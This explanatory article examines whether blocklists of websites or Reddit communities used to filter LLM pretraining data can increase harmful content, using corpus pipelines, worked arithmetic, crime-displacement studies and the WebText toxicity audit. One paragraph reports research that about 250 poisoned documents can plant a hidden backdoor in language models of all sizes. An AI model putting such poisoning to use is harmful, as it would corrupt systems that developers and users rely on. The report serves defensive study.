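# How lists of banned sources can increase the harms they target in AI training data

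## What is a source-level exclusion list, and where does it act?

A large language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that its builders take mostly from web pages. Many of those pages contain pornography, fraud, hate speech or other material that the builders do not want the model to learn. To keep it out, they often use an exclusion list, or blocklist, of sources whose text they drop regardless of what any single page says. A source is where a document comes from, which can be a website, an address, or the online community that linked to it.

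These lists take little effort to apply and often work. But the same text may appear at an unlisted address, and removing whole sources changes the mix of what remains, so a corpus can in principle end up with more of the targeted harm than it would have had without a list. Whether that happens depends partly on how else the builders process pages before adding them to the corpus.

### From web crawl to training text

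Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages run by a non-profit. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the Allen Institute for AI, describes in detail the later steps in building the corpus behind a family of open models.

The team began with 104 of the archive's snapshots, from mid-2013 to late 2024. A program extracted the readable text of each page from its HTML, which gave 252.6 billion documents. An address filter then removed documents whose web addresses matched blocklists of sites or words. The remaining documents went through mechanical checks on length, stray symbols and repetition within the text, and then a language filter that kept only English. The table gives the share of the original documents that each step removed and the share of processing time it took.

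| Step | Documents removed | Processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Address filters | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Length | 40.4% | 8.0% |
| Symbols | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Internal repetition | 12.5% | 31.4% |
| Boilerplate lines | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| Language | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Suspect sentences | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Quality classifiers | 0% | 24.6% |

The classifiers removed nothing because at this stage they only attached a score to each document, which the team used later.

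About 38.7 billion documents remained, and most of them were copies. The team then deduplicated the pool, keeping one version of each document. Removing exact copies cut it to 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion.

Then the team built the corpus back up to a preset size of about 6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They sorted the remaining web pages by topic and quality score, discarded the worst 40% within each topic, and repeated the best pages up to seven times to reach the target. Adding text after filtering to reach a planned size is called refill. When a list removes a site, the corpus need not shrink because other text replaces it, and the harmful fraction of the final corpus depends partly on the replacement text.

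### What a source list goes by

A program that applies a list of banned websites looks up the site's name and keeps or drops the page regardless of its text. It drops a bread recipe on a listed forum, but keeps a call for violence in the comments under a local news story if the newspaper isn't listed.

In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) looked for extremist speech in Dolma, an earlier open corpus from the Allen Institute. They drew 200,000 documents at random and used language models to flag candidates. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of the flagged texts closely and judged ten to be extremist and six more to be hate speech. Each of the sixteen came from a different website, and many were comments on ordinary message boards and information sites. A list of well-known extremist sites would have missed many of them.

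The same check also gave some support to lists. The notorious discussion board KiwiFarms accounted for five documents in the sample, and the two researchers concluded that some filtering by domain might be warranted. Dolma holds roughly 5 billion documents apart from computer code, so each sampled document stands for about 25,000, and a site that appears once in the sample may have contributed thousands of pages. The audit is good evidence that extremist text is scattered over many sites, but it doesn't reliably show that any one of them is too small to be worth listing.

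### Four kinds of source list

The simplest kind of source-level exclusion list is a list of websites. RefinedWeb, the 2023 corpus behind the Falcon language models, has a well-documented one. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, took about 4.6 million entries from a list that Fabrice Prigent maintains at Université Toulouse 1 Capitole in France. Prigent's list was originally meant to block sites for universities. A glossary entry at Rutgers University, the AI & Human Rights Index's *Blacklists UT1*, describes it as a regularly updated aid to cybersecurity and risk management, which is a different purpose from selecting training text for a language model.

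The categories reflect that origin. Of the entries that Penedo and colleagues used, 4,516,478 were adult sites, or nearly 99%. Another 42,445 were phishing or malware sites, 3,829 were dating sites and 1,365 were online casinos. The hate and racism category had 390 entries, fewer than one in ten thousand. A few hundred busy forums can hold a lot of text, so the number of entries understates how much they might remove. Still, the list is far more useful for removing pornography than for removing racism.

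Not every entry on a blocklist is there because someone thought it harmful. Penedo and colleagues also blocked Wikipedia and the research archive arXiv, since they expected other builders to add those separately and did not want them in twice. (They took some entries off as well, having found popular and harmless sites among them.)

Other builders have used longer lists or chosen entries differently. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *WanJuan-CC*, an English corpus from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, blocked about 13 million domains. Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, suspected that the French list covered Japanese sites poorly and added entries by a statistical rule. They blocked a whole host if more than one page in 200 contained an expression from their list of unacceptable phrases, or if more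 than one page in 1,000 contained the name of a dating site. The filter cut the corpus by about 7%, from 185.8 million pages to 173.4 million, though some of the removed pages were from Wikipedia, which they planned to add from another copy. They preferred catching harmful sites to sparing harmless ones, and say that the list contains many harmless sites.

The French list is still in use. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026), a pipeline for cleaning Common Crawl, applies it as the first filter after text extraction. In a test on 10,000 archive files, the list removed 12,057 documents, which held 0.26% of all tokens. *From Data to Device* (2026), a paper on a German-first model for mobile phones, uses the list to exclude adult sites, advertising, malware, phishing and fake news. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) applies several of the list's categories to the table of web addresses that a search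 model may return, rather than to a training corpus. Together with a separate malware list and a filter for addresses containing e-mail addresses or passwords, these categories removed 2.6% of the larger model's table. The adult category accounted for most of the removals.

Referrer lists exclude pages based on the community that shared the link. They suit corpora built from recommendations instead of a general crawl. OpenWebText, for example, collects pages that users of the discussion site Reddit linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. The builder of such a corpus can exclude links from chosen Reddit communities, which may remove an ordinary newspaper article because of where someone posted it. Other articles from the same newspaper stay in if they came through communities that are not on the list.

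Builders can also search web addresses for listed words, which lets them catch sites that nobody has catalogued yet. Penedo and colleagues set three levels of severity. A word that could only refer to pornography was enough to exclude a site if it appeared anywhere in the address, even inside a longer string, because fraudulent sites break up such words to escape simple matching. Less certain words had to appear whole. Milder ones such as "webcam" and "escort" counted only when two of them appeared together. The team kept short ambiguous strings off the strictest list because the letters of a vulgar word also appear in "Massachusetts". Gowtham and colleagues apply similar rules after the French list, and each removes only a further 0.01% to 0.06% of tokens.

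With an approved-source list, the builder instead names the sources to include and leaves out the rest of the web. The makers of ROOTS, the corpus behind the BLOOM language model, held hackathons with language-technology communities to choose web domains, and ended up with 539 according to Okazaki and colleagues. Penedo and colleagues describe hand-approved addresses as a response to the worry that heavy automatic filtering affects minorities most. They wanted between 3 and 6 trillion tokens and ruled out any labour-intensive human curation, so they did not adopt the practice.

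### Filters that read the page

A content filter accepts or rejects text based on the text itself. Its simplest form is a list of banned words. The builders of C4, a widely used corpus from 2020, discarded pages that contained any word on such a list. The other common form is a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to estimate, for example, whether a passage is toxic. Source lists and content filters can be used together. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline that blocks known malicious domains and then runs a classifier for sensitive content. Jin and colleagues combined four safety filters: their domain list, a list of 36,289 unsafe words, a toxicity classifier and a pornography classifier.

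Their pornography classifier also shows how a source list can shape a content filter. To train it, they took 100,000 documents from domains on a public list of pornographic sites and an equal number of non-pornographic documents, then used an automatic labelling service to refine the set to 60,000. The classifier judges pages by their content, but they first selected its pornographic examples by domain.

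Judging documents by their text also produces mistakes. When Nikolaev and Mattheis gave four language models the same definition of extremism and the same 200,000 documents, one model flagged 1,356 and another 301. A second check by a different model upheld 286 of the first model's flags and 176 of the other's. Mattheis then read 30 of the texts that had passed both stages, and four were news articles about extremist or terrorist events. A website list would have avoided this mistake, because a newspaper and an extremist forum have different addresses. But it would also have kept whatever readers wrote under the newspaper's articles.

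### Why builders use lists

The obvious reason is speed. In the *Olmo 3* pipeline, the address filters took 1.7% of processing time and the quality classifiers nearly a quarter. Classifiers also vary widely in speed. Gowtham and colleagues timed a light one at 30 minutes for 100 billion tokens and a heavier one, based on the language model BERT, at 1,290 minutes. Applying the list early also saves work in later steps. Penedo and colleagues ran theirs before any heavy computation, so they never had to extract text from the pages it removed. Okazaki and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both gave up that saving by applying their lists after deduplication, an order that also affects which copies of a page survive.

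Another reason Penedo and colleagues judged adult pages by address alone was that earlier research had found that classifiers remove too much text from minorities, and that lists of banned words remove legal and medical pages. A website list applies to whole sites rather than single pages, so its errors are fewer and easier to find by hand, but each can affect many pages.

A list is legally attractive because it is definite. Anyone who has it can check whether a site is on it, and the answer does not depend on a classifier's threshold. This matters more than speed for material that is a crime to possess, since a builder can hardly collect examples to train a classifier on. *Octen-WebGR* notes that child-protection organisations share lists of child abuse material through partnerships. Its developers did not check their own table against those lists.

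The Dolma audit provides slight evidence that official lists can work well before a corpus is collected. None of the 30 texts contained jihadist narratives. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that this may be because online platforms follow government and corporate lists of proscribed terrorist organisations, which concentrate on jihadist groups, so such text seldom reaches the public web. They add that the sources in this particular corpus may have held little of it anyway. Thirty texts are too few to decide between these explanations, but the first is plausible and, if correct, would count as a success for listing.

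### How much developers disclose

To judge whether a list helped, one has to know that it existed and what it removed. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and identified eight approaches to harmful text. These range from using only authoritative sources, such as Wikipedia, to saying only that the developer filters according to its own safety policy. Their table lists no filtering strategy for ten of its 37 models and corpora, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, and it lists only Falcon under website blocklists.

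That last figure surely understates how many builders use lists. The survey drew its models mainly from public leaderboards, and the entries date from 2024 or earlier. The table omits WanJuan-CC, the Japanese corpus and *Olmo 3*, all of which used address filters. *From Data to Device* calls the practice common.

Developers once published their filters and invited scrutiny, but Stranisci and Hardmeier found a later tendency to release neither the scripts nor the results. Even a report that mentions filtering may give little detail. Google's report on its Gemma models mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content" but gives no list, threshold or count. C4's builders, by contrast, released the corpus both with and without filtering, so anyone can compare the two.

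## What would count as a list increasing the harm it targets?

To judge whether a list increased harm, one has to compare two corpora that a builder could have made from the same material, one with the list and one without it. A corpus full of hate speech despite a list is no proof of a backfire, since it might have held even more. The answer also depends on which of five outcomes one measures:

- Harm count is the number of harmful documents left in the corpus.
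- Harm share is harmful documents as a fraction of all documents left.
- The conditional harm rate is the harmful fraction among documents on one subject, such as those that mention a particular ethnic group.
- The trained model's behaviour is what the model writes, or helps its users do.
- Harm on the open web is how much of the material people publish and read, whether or not anyone trains a model on it.

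A list can improve one of these and worsen another, sometimes through arithmetic alone.

It also matters which harm the list was meant to reduce. The French blocklist is mostly aimed at pornography. Suppose such a list removes 5% of a corpus's pages, none of them racist. If 2% of the corpus was racist before, 2.1% is now, although the number of racist pages hasn't changed. A builder would want to know about this increase, but racism is not the harm the list targeted.

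### How the harm share can rise

Let H be the harm share before anyone applies the list. The listed sources hold a fraction W of all documents, and a fraction h of their documents are harmful. The list removes all documents from these sources, but a fraction d of the harmful ones reappears at unlisted addresses. Assume for now that none of the harmless ones reappear.

As a fraction of the original corpus, the list takes out Wh harmful documents and dWh come back, which leaves H − (1 − d)Wh. The whole corpus loses W and regains dWh. So:

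new harm share = (H − (1 − d)Wh) / (1 − W + dWh)

This is greater than H when:

d > (h − H) / (h(1 − H))

In this example, a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 2% are harmful. The listed sources hold 5% of the documents, and 10% of those are harmful, so the list removes 5,000 harmful documents and 45,000 harmless ones. The last column of the table gives the number of harmful documents if the builder then restores the corpus to its original size with text that has the same share of harmful documents as the filtered corpus.

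| d | Harmful documents left | All documents left | Harm share | Harmful documents after refill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.00% | – |
| 0 | 15,000 | 950,000 | 1.58% | 15,789 |
| 0.5 | 17,500 | 952,500 | 1.84% | 18,373 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 955,000 | 2.09% | 20,942 |
| 1.5 | 22,500 | 957,500 | 2.35% | 23,499 |

The break-even value of d is about 0.82, so more than four-fifths of the harmful documents would have to reappear before the list did worse than having no list. The harmful share can rise even when slightly fewer harmful documents remain, because the list also removed 45,000 harmless ones.

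W does not appear in the break-even condition, so adding more sites of the same kind to a list makes the effect larger but doesn't change its direction. The direction depends on how concentrated the harm is in the listed sources. If half of their documents were harmful, the break-even would be 0.98, and the list could hardly backfire in this way unless it failed completely. If only 3% were harmful, the break-even would be 0.34. If the listed sources were cleaner than the corpus as a whole, the harmful share would rise even with no displacement, for example from 2% to 2.05% with h at 1%.

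Builders can make that last mistake without noticing. Okazaki and colleagues blocked a Japanese host if more than one in 200 of its pages contained a listed phrase. In a corpus where one page in 50 was harmful, such a rule could block some hosts that were cleaner than average.

The break-even also depends on the assumption about how often harmless documents reappear. If they reappear at the same rate as the harmful ones, the break-even is 1 whenever the listed sources are worse than average. If they reappear more often, it is above 1. This is quite possible with a referrer list, since an ordinary news article shared in a banned community has probably also been shared elsewhere. A list risks increasing the harm when it bans a source whose worst material has many copies elsewhere and whose harmless material has none.

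### What refilling the corpus changes

Without refill, the harm count rises only if d is greater than 1, that is, if more harmful documents come back than the list removed. This can happen if, say, readers of a closed site repost its pages at three new addresses.

If the corpus is refilled to its original size with the new mix of documents, the number of harmful documents increases once d exceeds 0.82, rather than 1, because a corpus of the same size with a higher share of harmful documents contains more of them. When d is 0.9, the list leaves 19,500 harmful documents in the smaller corpus, 500 fewer than before, but refilling raises the number to about 20,430.

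A builder can refill the corpus with cleaner text, though. *Olmo 3* repeated its best pages, which presumably contained less harm than average. If the replacement text contains no harm, the share and count of harmful documents exceed their original levels only if d is above 1. Replacement text can also cancel a list's reduction in harm. With d at 0.5 in the example, the builder needs 47,500 documents to restore the original size, and the final corpus contains more harm than the original if more than about 5.3% of them are harmful. With no displacement, the replacements would need a higher share of harmful documents than the listed sources had.

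### When one subject gets worse

Suppose 10,000 documents in a corpus mention a group and 1,000 of them are hostile to it. The list removes 3,000 of these documents, including 200 of the hostile ones. That leaves 800 hostile documents among 7,000, so the harm count for this subject has fallen by a fifth while the conditional harm rate has risen from 10% to 11.4%.

This happens because hostility was less common in the removed documents (6.7%) than in the rest. Members of the group may have written many of the removed documents, on a forum that got onto the list for other reasons.

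The two examples could describe the same corpus. The 3,000 documents could be among the 50,000 that the list removed from the million, and the 200 hostile ones could be among the 5,000 harmful ones it removed. With no displacement, the builder would see the overall harm share fall from 2% to 1.58% and conclude that the list had worked, which is true by that measure. Someone who looked only at text about the group would find 30% less of it, with a higher share of hostile documents in what remained. Refilling the corpus at the new mix would not lower that share, because it would add hostile and harmless documents about the group in the same proportion as those that remained.

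### Whether the count or the share matters to the model

Neither measure suits every harm. The strongest case for counting comes from research on poisoning, where an attacker plants documents in the training data to give a model a hidden behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree, even though the largest models saw over 20 times more clean data. Diluting the bad documents with good ones does little to prevent this kind of harm.

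For other material, its share of the training data matters a great deal. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested how many of the facts models could recall. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the mix or less, but about 80% of them at 40%. Longer training barely helped. At a 20% share, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues explain that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it most reduces prediction errors.

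The poisoned documents all trained the model in one behaviour, the backdoor, while the biographies contained more than a million separate facts. Gu and colleagues found that models learned more when the same share of the mix held fewer biographies, each repeated more often. Many copies of a few hostile texts might therefore affect a model more than the same number of unrelated hostile texts, although neither study tested hostile text. The critical share also falls as models grow, so a small test model may fail to learn material that a large one learns.

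The model's behaviour can also move in the opposite direction from the corpus. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They had the models continue prompts, many of them about minorities, and scored the results for toxicity from 0 to 100. Straight after this first training, the model without 4chan text scored 41.4 and the model with 10% scored 49.5, so leaving the forum out reduced toxicity on this measure.

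But developers rarely release a model in that state. When Li and colleagues weakly steered both models, by shifting their internal activations away from toxicity as they generated text, the scores were 36.3 without 4chan text and 16.3 with it. Steering reduced general language ability by nearly the same amount in both. Further training on an AI system's preferences between answers gave scores of 38.9 and 27.5. The researchers suggest that a model trained on toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, the benefit from steering shrank. These were small models, and a forum that is almost entirely toxic is an extreme case, so the result doesn't show that developers should add such text, but it does mean that a lower share of harmful text doesn't by itself prove a model is safer.

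### A fixed archive and a public ban

When a builder applies a private list to old Common Crawl snapshots, nobody outside the team changes their behaviour, because the pages are already in the archive and the people who run the listed sites don't know about the list. Nothing moves, so d can only reflect how the builder handles copies.

Suppose a harmful page sits on a listed site and also on an unlisted mirror, and the builder keeps one copy of every text. Without the list, one copy survives. If the builder applies the list first, the mirror's copy still survives, so d is 1. If the builder deduplicates first and keeps the listed copy, the list then removes the only one left and d is 0. With exact copies, d cannot exceed 1. Near-copies allow a rare exception, because two pages may count as duplicates only through their resemblance to a third. If the list removes that third page before deduplication,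 both may survive. So in a fixed archive a list can raise the harm share or a conditional rate, and refill can then raise the count, but the list will rarely increase the number of copies of a text.

People do respond to a public ban, such as a platform closing a community or a government blocking a broadcaster. Authors may move to another site or give up, and supporters may copy the banned material in protest. Later crawls collect the moved and copied material, so d can be well above 1. It can also be negative if the ban discourages similar material at unbanned sources. In the example above, a d of −0.2 would lower the harm share to 1.48%, below what deleting the listed sources alone would achieve.

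A ban can also affect the open web and the corpus differently. If a community that was shut down moves to an obscure site and posts as much as before, fewer people may read it, which reduces harm on the open web. But a crawler that reaches the new site still collects as many documents.

A published training-data list falls somewhere between the two. Most sites lose no visitors by being listed, so their owners have little reason to react. But someone who wants language models to repeat their material does have a reason, and can check the list to see which addresses to avoid.

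### How often crime moves

Criminologists have long studied the similar question of whether preventing crime in one place just moves it somewhere else. They call this displacement. When crime also falls in places that nobody targeted, they call it diffusion of benefits. Their reviews give a rough base rate of these outcomes for public bans, but not for private lists applied to an archive.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes crime harder by changing a place or product, for example by redesigning a tram stop or securing cash machines. Across 574 checks for the two effects, displacement appeared in 26% and diffusion in 27%. A breakdown in *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, shows that the results varied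 by type of movement. Crime moved to another place, the nearest equivalent of a new web address, in 23% of the checks for it, while diffusion to other places appeared in 37%. Offenders switched to other targets in 33% of the relevant checks, while diffusion to other targets appeared in 24%.

The 26% is the proportion of checks that found displacement, not the proportion of crime that moved, so it should not be read as an estimate of d. To measure how much crime moved, criminologists use a weighted displacement quotient, which compares the change in a surrounding area with the change in the target area. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix C*, a quotient between 0 and −1 means some crime moved but the intervention still did some good. A quotient below −1 means displacement wiped out the gain, which corresponds roughly to d exceeding 1. Only 13 of the 102 evaluations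 had enough data for Guerette and Bowers to weigh movement between places against the gain, and in those the gain was larger on average. The Center also warns that many of the evaluations had designs too weak for a confident finding either way.

Later reviews of policing are more favourable. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 65 studies of extra policing at the worst addresses and street corners. Of 40 tests for side effects nearby, 29 leaned towards crime falling there too and 11 towards crime moving there. Only one of those 11 was statistically significant. It came from a study of foot patrols in Philadelphia, which still prevented more violent crime than they displaced.

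*Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, Schnell and Welsh, 2024) reviewed 59 programmes against problems such as vandalism and public drinking. Of 30 tests for displacement or diffusion, 14 found only diffusion, 10 found neither, 3 found both and 3 found only displacement. Crime rose in the targeted area itself in only two of the 59 programmes. The two policing reviews share many studies, so their findings are not independent.

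The largest experiment, in Bogotá, had less encouraging results. Researchers and the city identified 1,919 high-crime street segments and chose some at random to receive roughly double the usual patrol time for eight months. The research network J-PAL's *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia* reports that most of the crime appears to have moved to nearby streets. After adding up the effects on treated streets and on more than 77,000 others within 250 metres, the researchers could rule out a citywide improvement of more than 2% to 3%. Braga and colleagues report that the estimated displacement of property crime was greater than the reduction, which corresponds to a d above 1.

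The experiment's size may be part of the reason. A tiny increase on each of 77,000 streets is hard to detect on any one of them, and most earlier studies looked only a block or two away. Banned material online is hard to trace for the same reason if it scatters thinly over thousands of sites.

Blattman, Green and colleagues suggest in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021) that crimes with a lasting motive, such as theft for money, move elsewhere more readily than crimes of passion. If that's right, a committed propagandist would probably find a new site after a ban, while a casual abuser would probably give up. But the evidence for this distinction is shaky. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) reanalyses the Bogotá data with a different statistical method and finds that violent crime was displaced within 125 metres (significant only at the 10% level after correction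 for multiple tests), but finds no displacement of property crime.

These figures may understate displacement online. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, offenders are reluctant to move largely because learning an unfamiliar area takes effort and operating there is risky. Moving to another website takes far less effort, and a copied page can appear at many addresses at once. Even so, the reviews give good reason not to assume that banned material always comes back in full. Studies of banned online communities, discussed later, measure the response more directly.

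## Why did GPT-2's training data measure more toxic than a copy made without its list?

Direct comparisons are scarce because builders rarely make the same corpus both with and without a list. The closest comparison involves GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019. OpenAI trained it on WebText, a corpus of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and used a referrer list to exclude links from offensive communities. Two students then made an imitation of WebText, apparently without a list. Researchers scored both corpora in 2020 and found that the share of toxic documents was twice as high in WebText as in the imitation.

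The list is very unlikely to have caused the gap, even though the result looks like a backfire. But the list did let through tens of thousands of pages that users had shared in communities Reddit later closed or hid.

### How OpenAI made WebText, and how two students copied it

OpenAI's researchers wanted a large and varied corpus but had found much of Common Crawl unintelligible, so they relied on Reddit's users to select pages. Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they collected pages outside Reddit that users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes), which gave 45 million links. The version they used for GPT-2 excluded links created after December 2017 and held slightly over 8 million documents after deduplication and some cleaning. They also removed every Wikipedia page, because many test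 sets draw on Wikipedia.

The GPT-2 paper's account of the dataset doesn't mention a list of banned communities. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), the study that later scored both corpora, does. Citing OpenAI's model card, a short public description of GPT-2, it reports a blocklist of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive communities. It also mentions a list of "bad" words, so WebText may have gone through a simple content filter too.

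OpenAI did not release WebText. In 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then master's students in computer science, put their own version online, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2019) describes how they took links from an archive of Reddit posts, removed repeated links and downloaded the pages. They then dropped pages that were not in English, near-duplicates, and anything shorter than 128 tokens, which left 8,013,769 documents. The description mentions no list of communities.

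### What the audit found

Gehman and colleagues scored both corpora with the Perspective API, which estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely readers are to find a text rude or hateful enough to leave a discussion. They counted a document as toxic if it scored at least 0.5. By that measure, 4.3% of WebText (roughly 340,000 documents) and 2.1% of OpenWebText (roughly 170,000) were toxic.

The team also traced where Reddit users had shared the pages by matching OpenWebText's web addresses to an archive of Reddit posts and a list of communities that Reddit had banned (closed) or quarantined (hidden behind a warning). Users had shared at least 212,000 of the documents, or 2.6% of the corpus, in these communities. Those documents were substantially more toxic than the rest.

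WebText doesn't include its documents' web addresses, so the team looked for documents that nearly matched one in OpenWebText. They found at least 2.3 million, about 29% of WebText. At least 63,000 of these had been linked from banned or quarantined communities, including 40,000 from r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights. The true numbers are probably higher, because the records of which communities linked to each document were incomplete and the team could not trace the other 71% of WebText.

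Some of these pages were openly abusive. One document from r/WhiteRights accuses an "anti White media" of lying and calls for publicly shaming its members. But many others were probably ordinary journalism, since almost all of the most common sites in OpenWebText are news sites.

Pages shared in banned or quarantined communities make up 2.6% of OpenWebText and 2.7% of the OpenWebText documents that also appear in GPT-2's training data. As a rough test, the second figure should be clearly lower if OpenAI's list worked well against those communities. Since it isn't, either the list didn't include those communities or their pages got in by other routes. The test doesn't cover explicit communities that Reddit left open, where the list may have worked better.

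### Why a referrer list leaks

Several posts can link to the same page, and a referrer list removes the page only if every post that would have brought it in came from a listed community. Suppose half of the qualifying posts that link to a certain kind of page come from listed communities, independently of each other. A page with one qualifying post then has a 50% chance of removal, but a page with five has a chance of about 3% (0.5 to the fifth power), so popular pages nearly always stay in the data.

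Keeping a page that a banned community recommends is sometimes reasonable. If a newspaper article is popular both on r/The_Donald and on a gardening forum, there is little reason to drop it. The list does exclude pages that only a hateful community recommends, and these may well be the worst ones. But a hateful page that spreads widely will get through, and it is also likely to have copies elsewhere.

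A list's effect also depends on whether repeated links are removed before or after it is applied. OpenWebText's builders removed them at the start. If a builder did that and kept only one post for each page, the list would then drop the page whenever that post came from a listed community, even if a hundred other posts had shared it. Fewer pages shared in listed communities would get through, but which pages were removed would depend partly on which post the program happened to keep.

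A list can also come too late. Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald in June 2019, about 18 months after the last link in the version of WebText used to train GPT-2, so the quarantine could not have affected the links in that dataset. A dataset builder who relied on Reddit's decisions in 2017 would have had no reason to exclude the community. But its reputation was already public. Gehman and colleagues cite a 2017 article by Aja Romano about Reddit's refusal to act against it. OpenAI could have listed it on its own judgement, but would then have had to decide whether a large political forum counted as offensive.

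A referrer list also can't exclude toxic websites that people share everywhere. At least 272,000 of the documents common to both corpora came from news sites with low or mixed ratings for factual reliability, over four times as many as came from banned or quarantined communities. Less reliable news sites tended to have a higher proportion of toxic documents (the rank correlation between reliability and this proportion was −0.35). OpenAI would have needed a list of websites to exclude these sites, and that would also have removed many harmless articles.

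### Whether the list could have doubled the toxic share

Leaks explain why the list failed to remove certain pages, but not why WebText measured more toxic than a corpus made without a list. Since OpenAI applied the list privately to existing links, it could only have raised the toxic share by removing a larger proportion of the non-toxic pages than of the toxic ones.

Suppose WebText would have been 2.1% toxic without the list, like OpenWebText. If the list removed only harmless documents, and they made up a fraction x of the corpus, the toxic share would rise to 2.1% / (1 − x). For that share to reach 4.3%, the list would have had to remove 51% of the corpus.

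Blocking a list of offensive communities would remove far less than half of the text. Removing every page shared in banned or quarantined communities would take out 2.6% of OpenWebText. Even if none of those pages were toxic, the toxic share would rise only from 2.1% to 2.16%. OpenAI's list also covered sexually explicit communities, and nobody knows how much text they would have supplied. But it's hard to believe they would have supplied half of the text when news sites dominate the unfiltered version.

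WebText excluded Wikipedia, a large source with little toxic text. The published description of OpenWebText doesn't mention excluding it. If the students kept Wikipedia, that may explain a small part of the gap. Removing a harmless source that makes up 5% of a corpus would raise the toxic share from 2.1% to 2.2%.

The comparison is good evidence that the list wasn't enough to keep toxic text out, but very weak evidence that it increased toxicity. Gehman and colleagues don't blame the list. They write that WebText was twice as toxic as the copy "despite" it, and suggest that both corpora simply reflect how common toxic language is online, which an earlier study put at 0.1% to 3%. WebText's 4.3% is somewhat above that range, so it still needs an explanation.

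### Other differences between the two corpora

Gehman and colleagues say that the two corpora cover different but overlapping periods. *WebText Background*, by EleutherAI, which later built a larger version of OpenWebText, gives December 2017 as the end of both. If that's right, the dates of the links probably explain little, and the dates of the downloads may matter more. The students downloaded their pages after OpenAI had, and some pages would have changed or disappeared by then. If site owners had taken down abusive pages more often than others, the later corpus would measure as less toxic.

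The text extraction also differed. OpenAI used two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, while the students used only Newspaper. If one method kept readers' comments and the other dropped them, the same news story could be toxic in only one corpus.

This may also be why the overlap is so small. Gehman and colleagues broke each document into overlapping strings of five characters and counted two documents as the same if they shared at least 90% of their combined strings. Two extractions of one article could easily fail that test if only one included a menu or a few comments. The share of web pages in common may therefore be well above 29%, and part of the toxicity gap may come from differences in how the programs extracted text from the same pages.

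Near-identical documents should get near-identical toxicity scores, so nearly all of the gap must come from documents the two datasets don't share. If 2.1% of the shared documents are toxic, then about 5.2% of WebText's remaining documents must be. Reading a few hundred of those would probably show what went wrong.

The Perspective API also scores text on labels besides toxicity, and those scores make the result look stranger. The table gives the percentage of documents in each corpus that scored at least 0.5 on each label.

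| Label | WebText | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Severe toxicity | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Profanity | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Insult | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Sexual | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Identity attack | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Threat | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Flirtation | 4.3% | 7.9% |

WebText scores lower on threats, flirtation and attacks on people's identity. The identity scores are not enough to show that the list slightly reduced hate speech, just as the toxicity scores are not enough to blame it for the higher toxicity, because the other differences between the corpora affect both.

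WebText's figures vary surprisingly little. They all lie between 4.1% and 5.0%, while OpenWebText's run from 1.4% to 7.9%. Severe toxicity should be much rarer than toxicity, as it is in OpenWebText, but in WebText the two are almost equal. About 4% of WebText's documents may have scored high on every label, which garbled text or a scoring fault might cause. If so, the share of WebText that is actually toxic could be far below 4.3%, and perhaps below OpenWebText's. This is a guess, but anyone with the scores could check whether the same documents exceed 0.5 on every label.

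### How far to trust the toxicity scores

Three of the researchers read 100 documents from OpenWebText and reported 88% agreement with the toxicity scores. That is respectable for such a subjective judgement, but a 12% disagreement rate is large compared with the 2.2-percentage-point gap between the two corpora. Errors that affect both corpora equally would cancel out. But the team didn't check a sample from GPT-2's training data, where the odd pattern appeared, so we can't tell whether the errors were equal.

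Perspective gives higher toxicity scores to text that is likely to be in African American English, with a correlation of 0.16 in prompts that Gehman and colleagues took from OpenWebText. Earlier studies found that such systems also overrate harmless sentences that mention a minority, such as a man saying he is gay. A corpus with more text by or about minorities can therefore look more toxic without being more hostile, and a list that excluded such text would seem to reduce toxicity more than it did.

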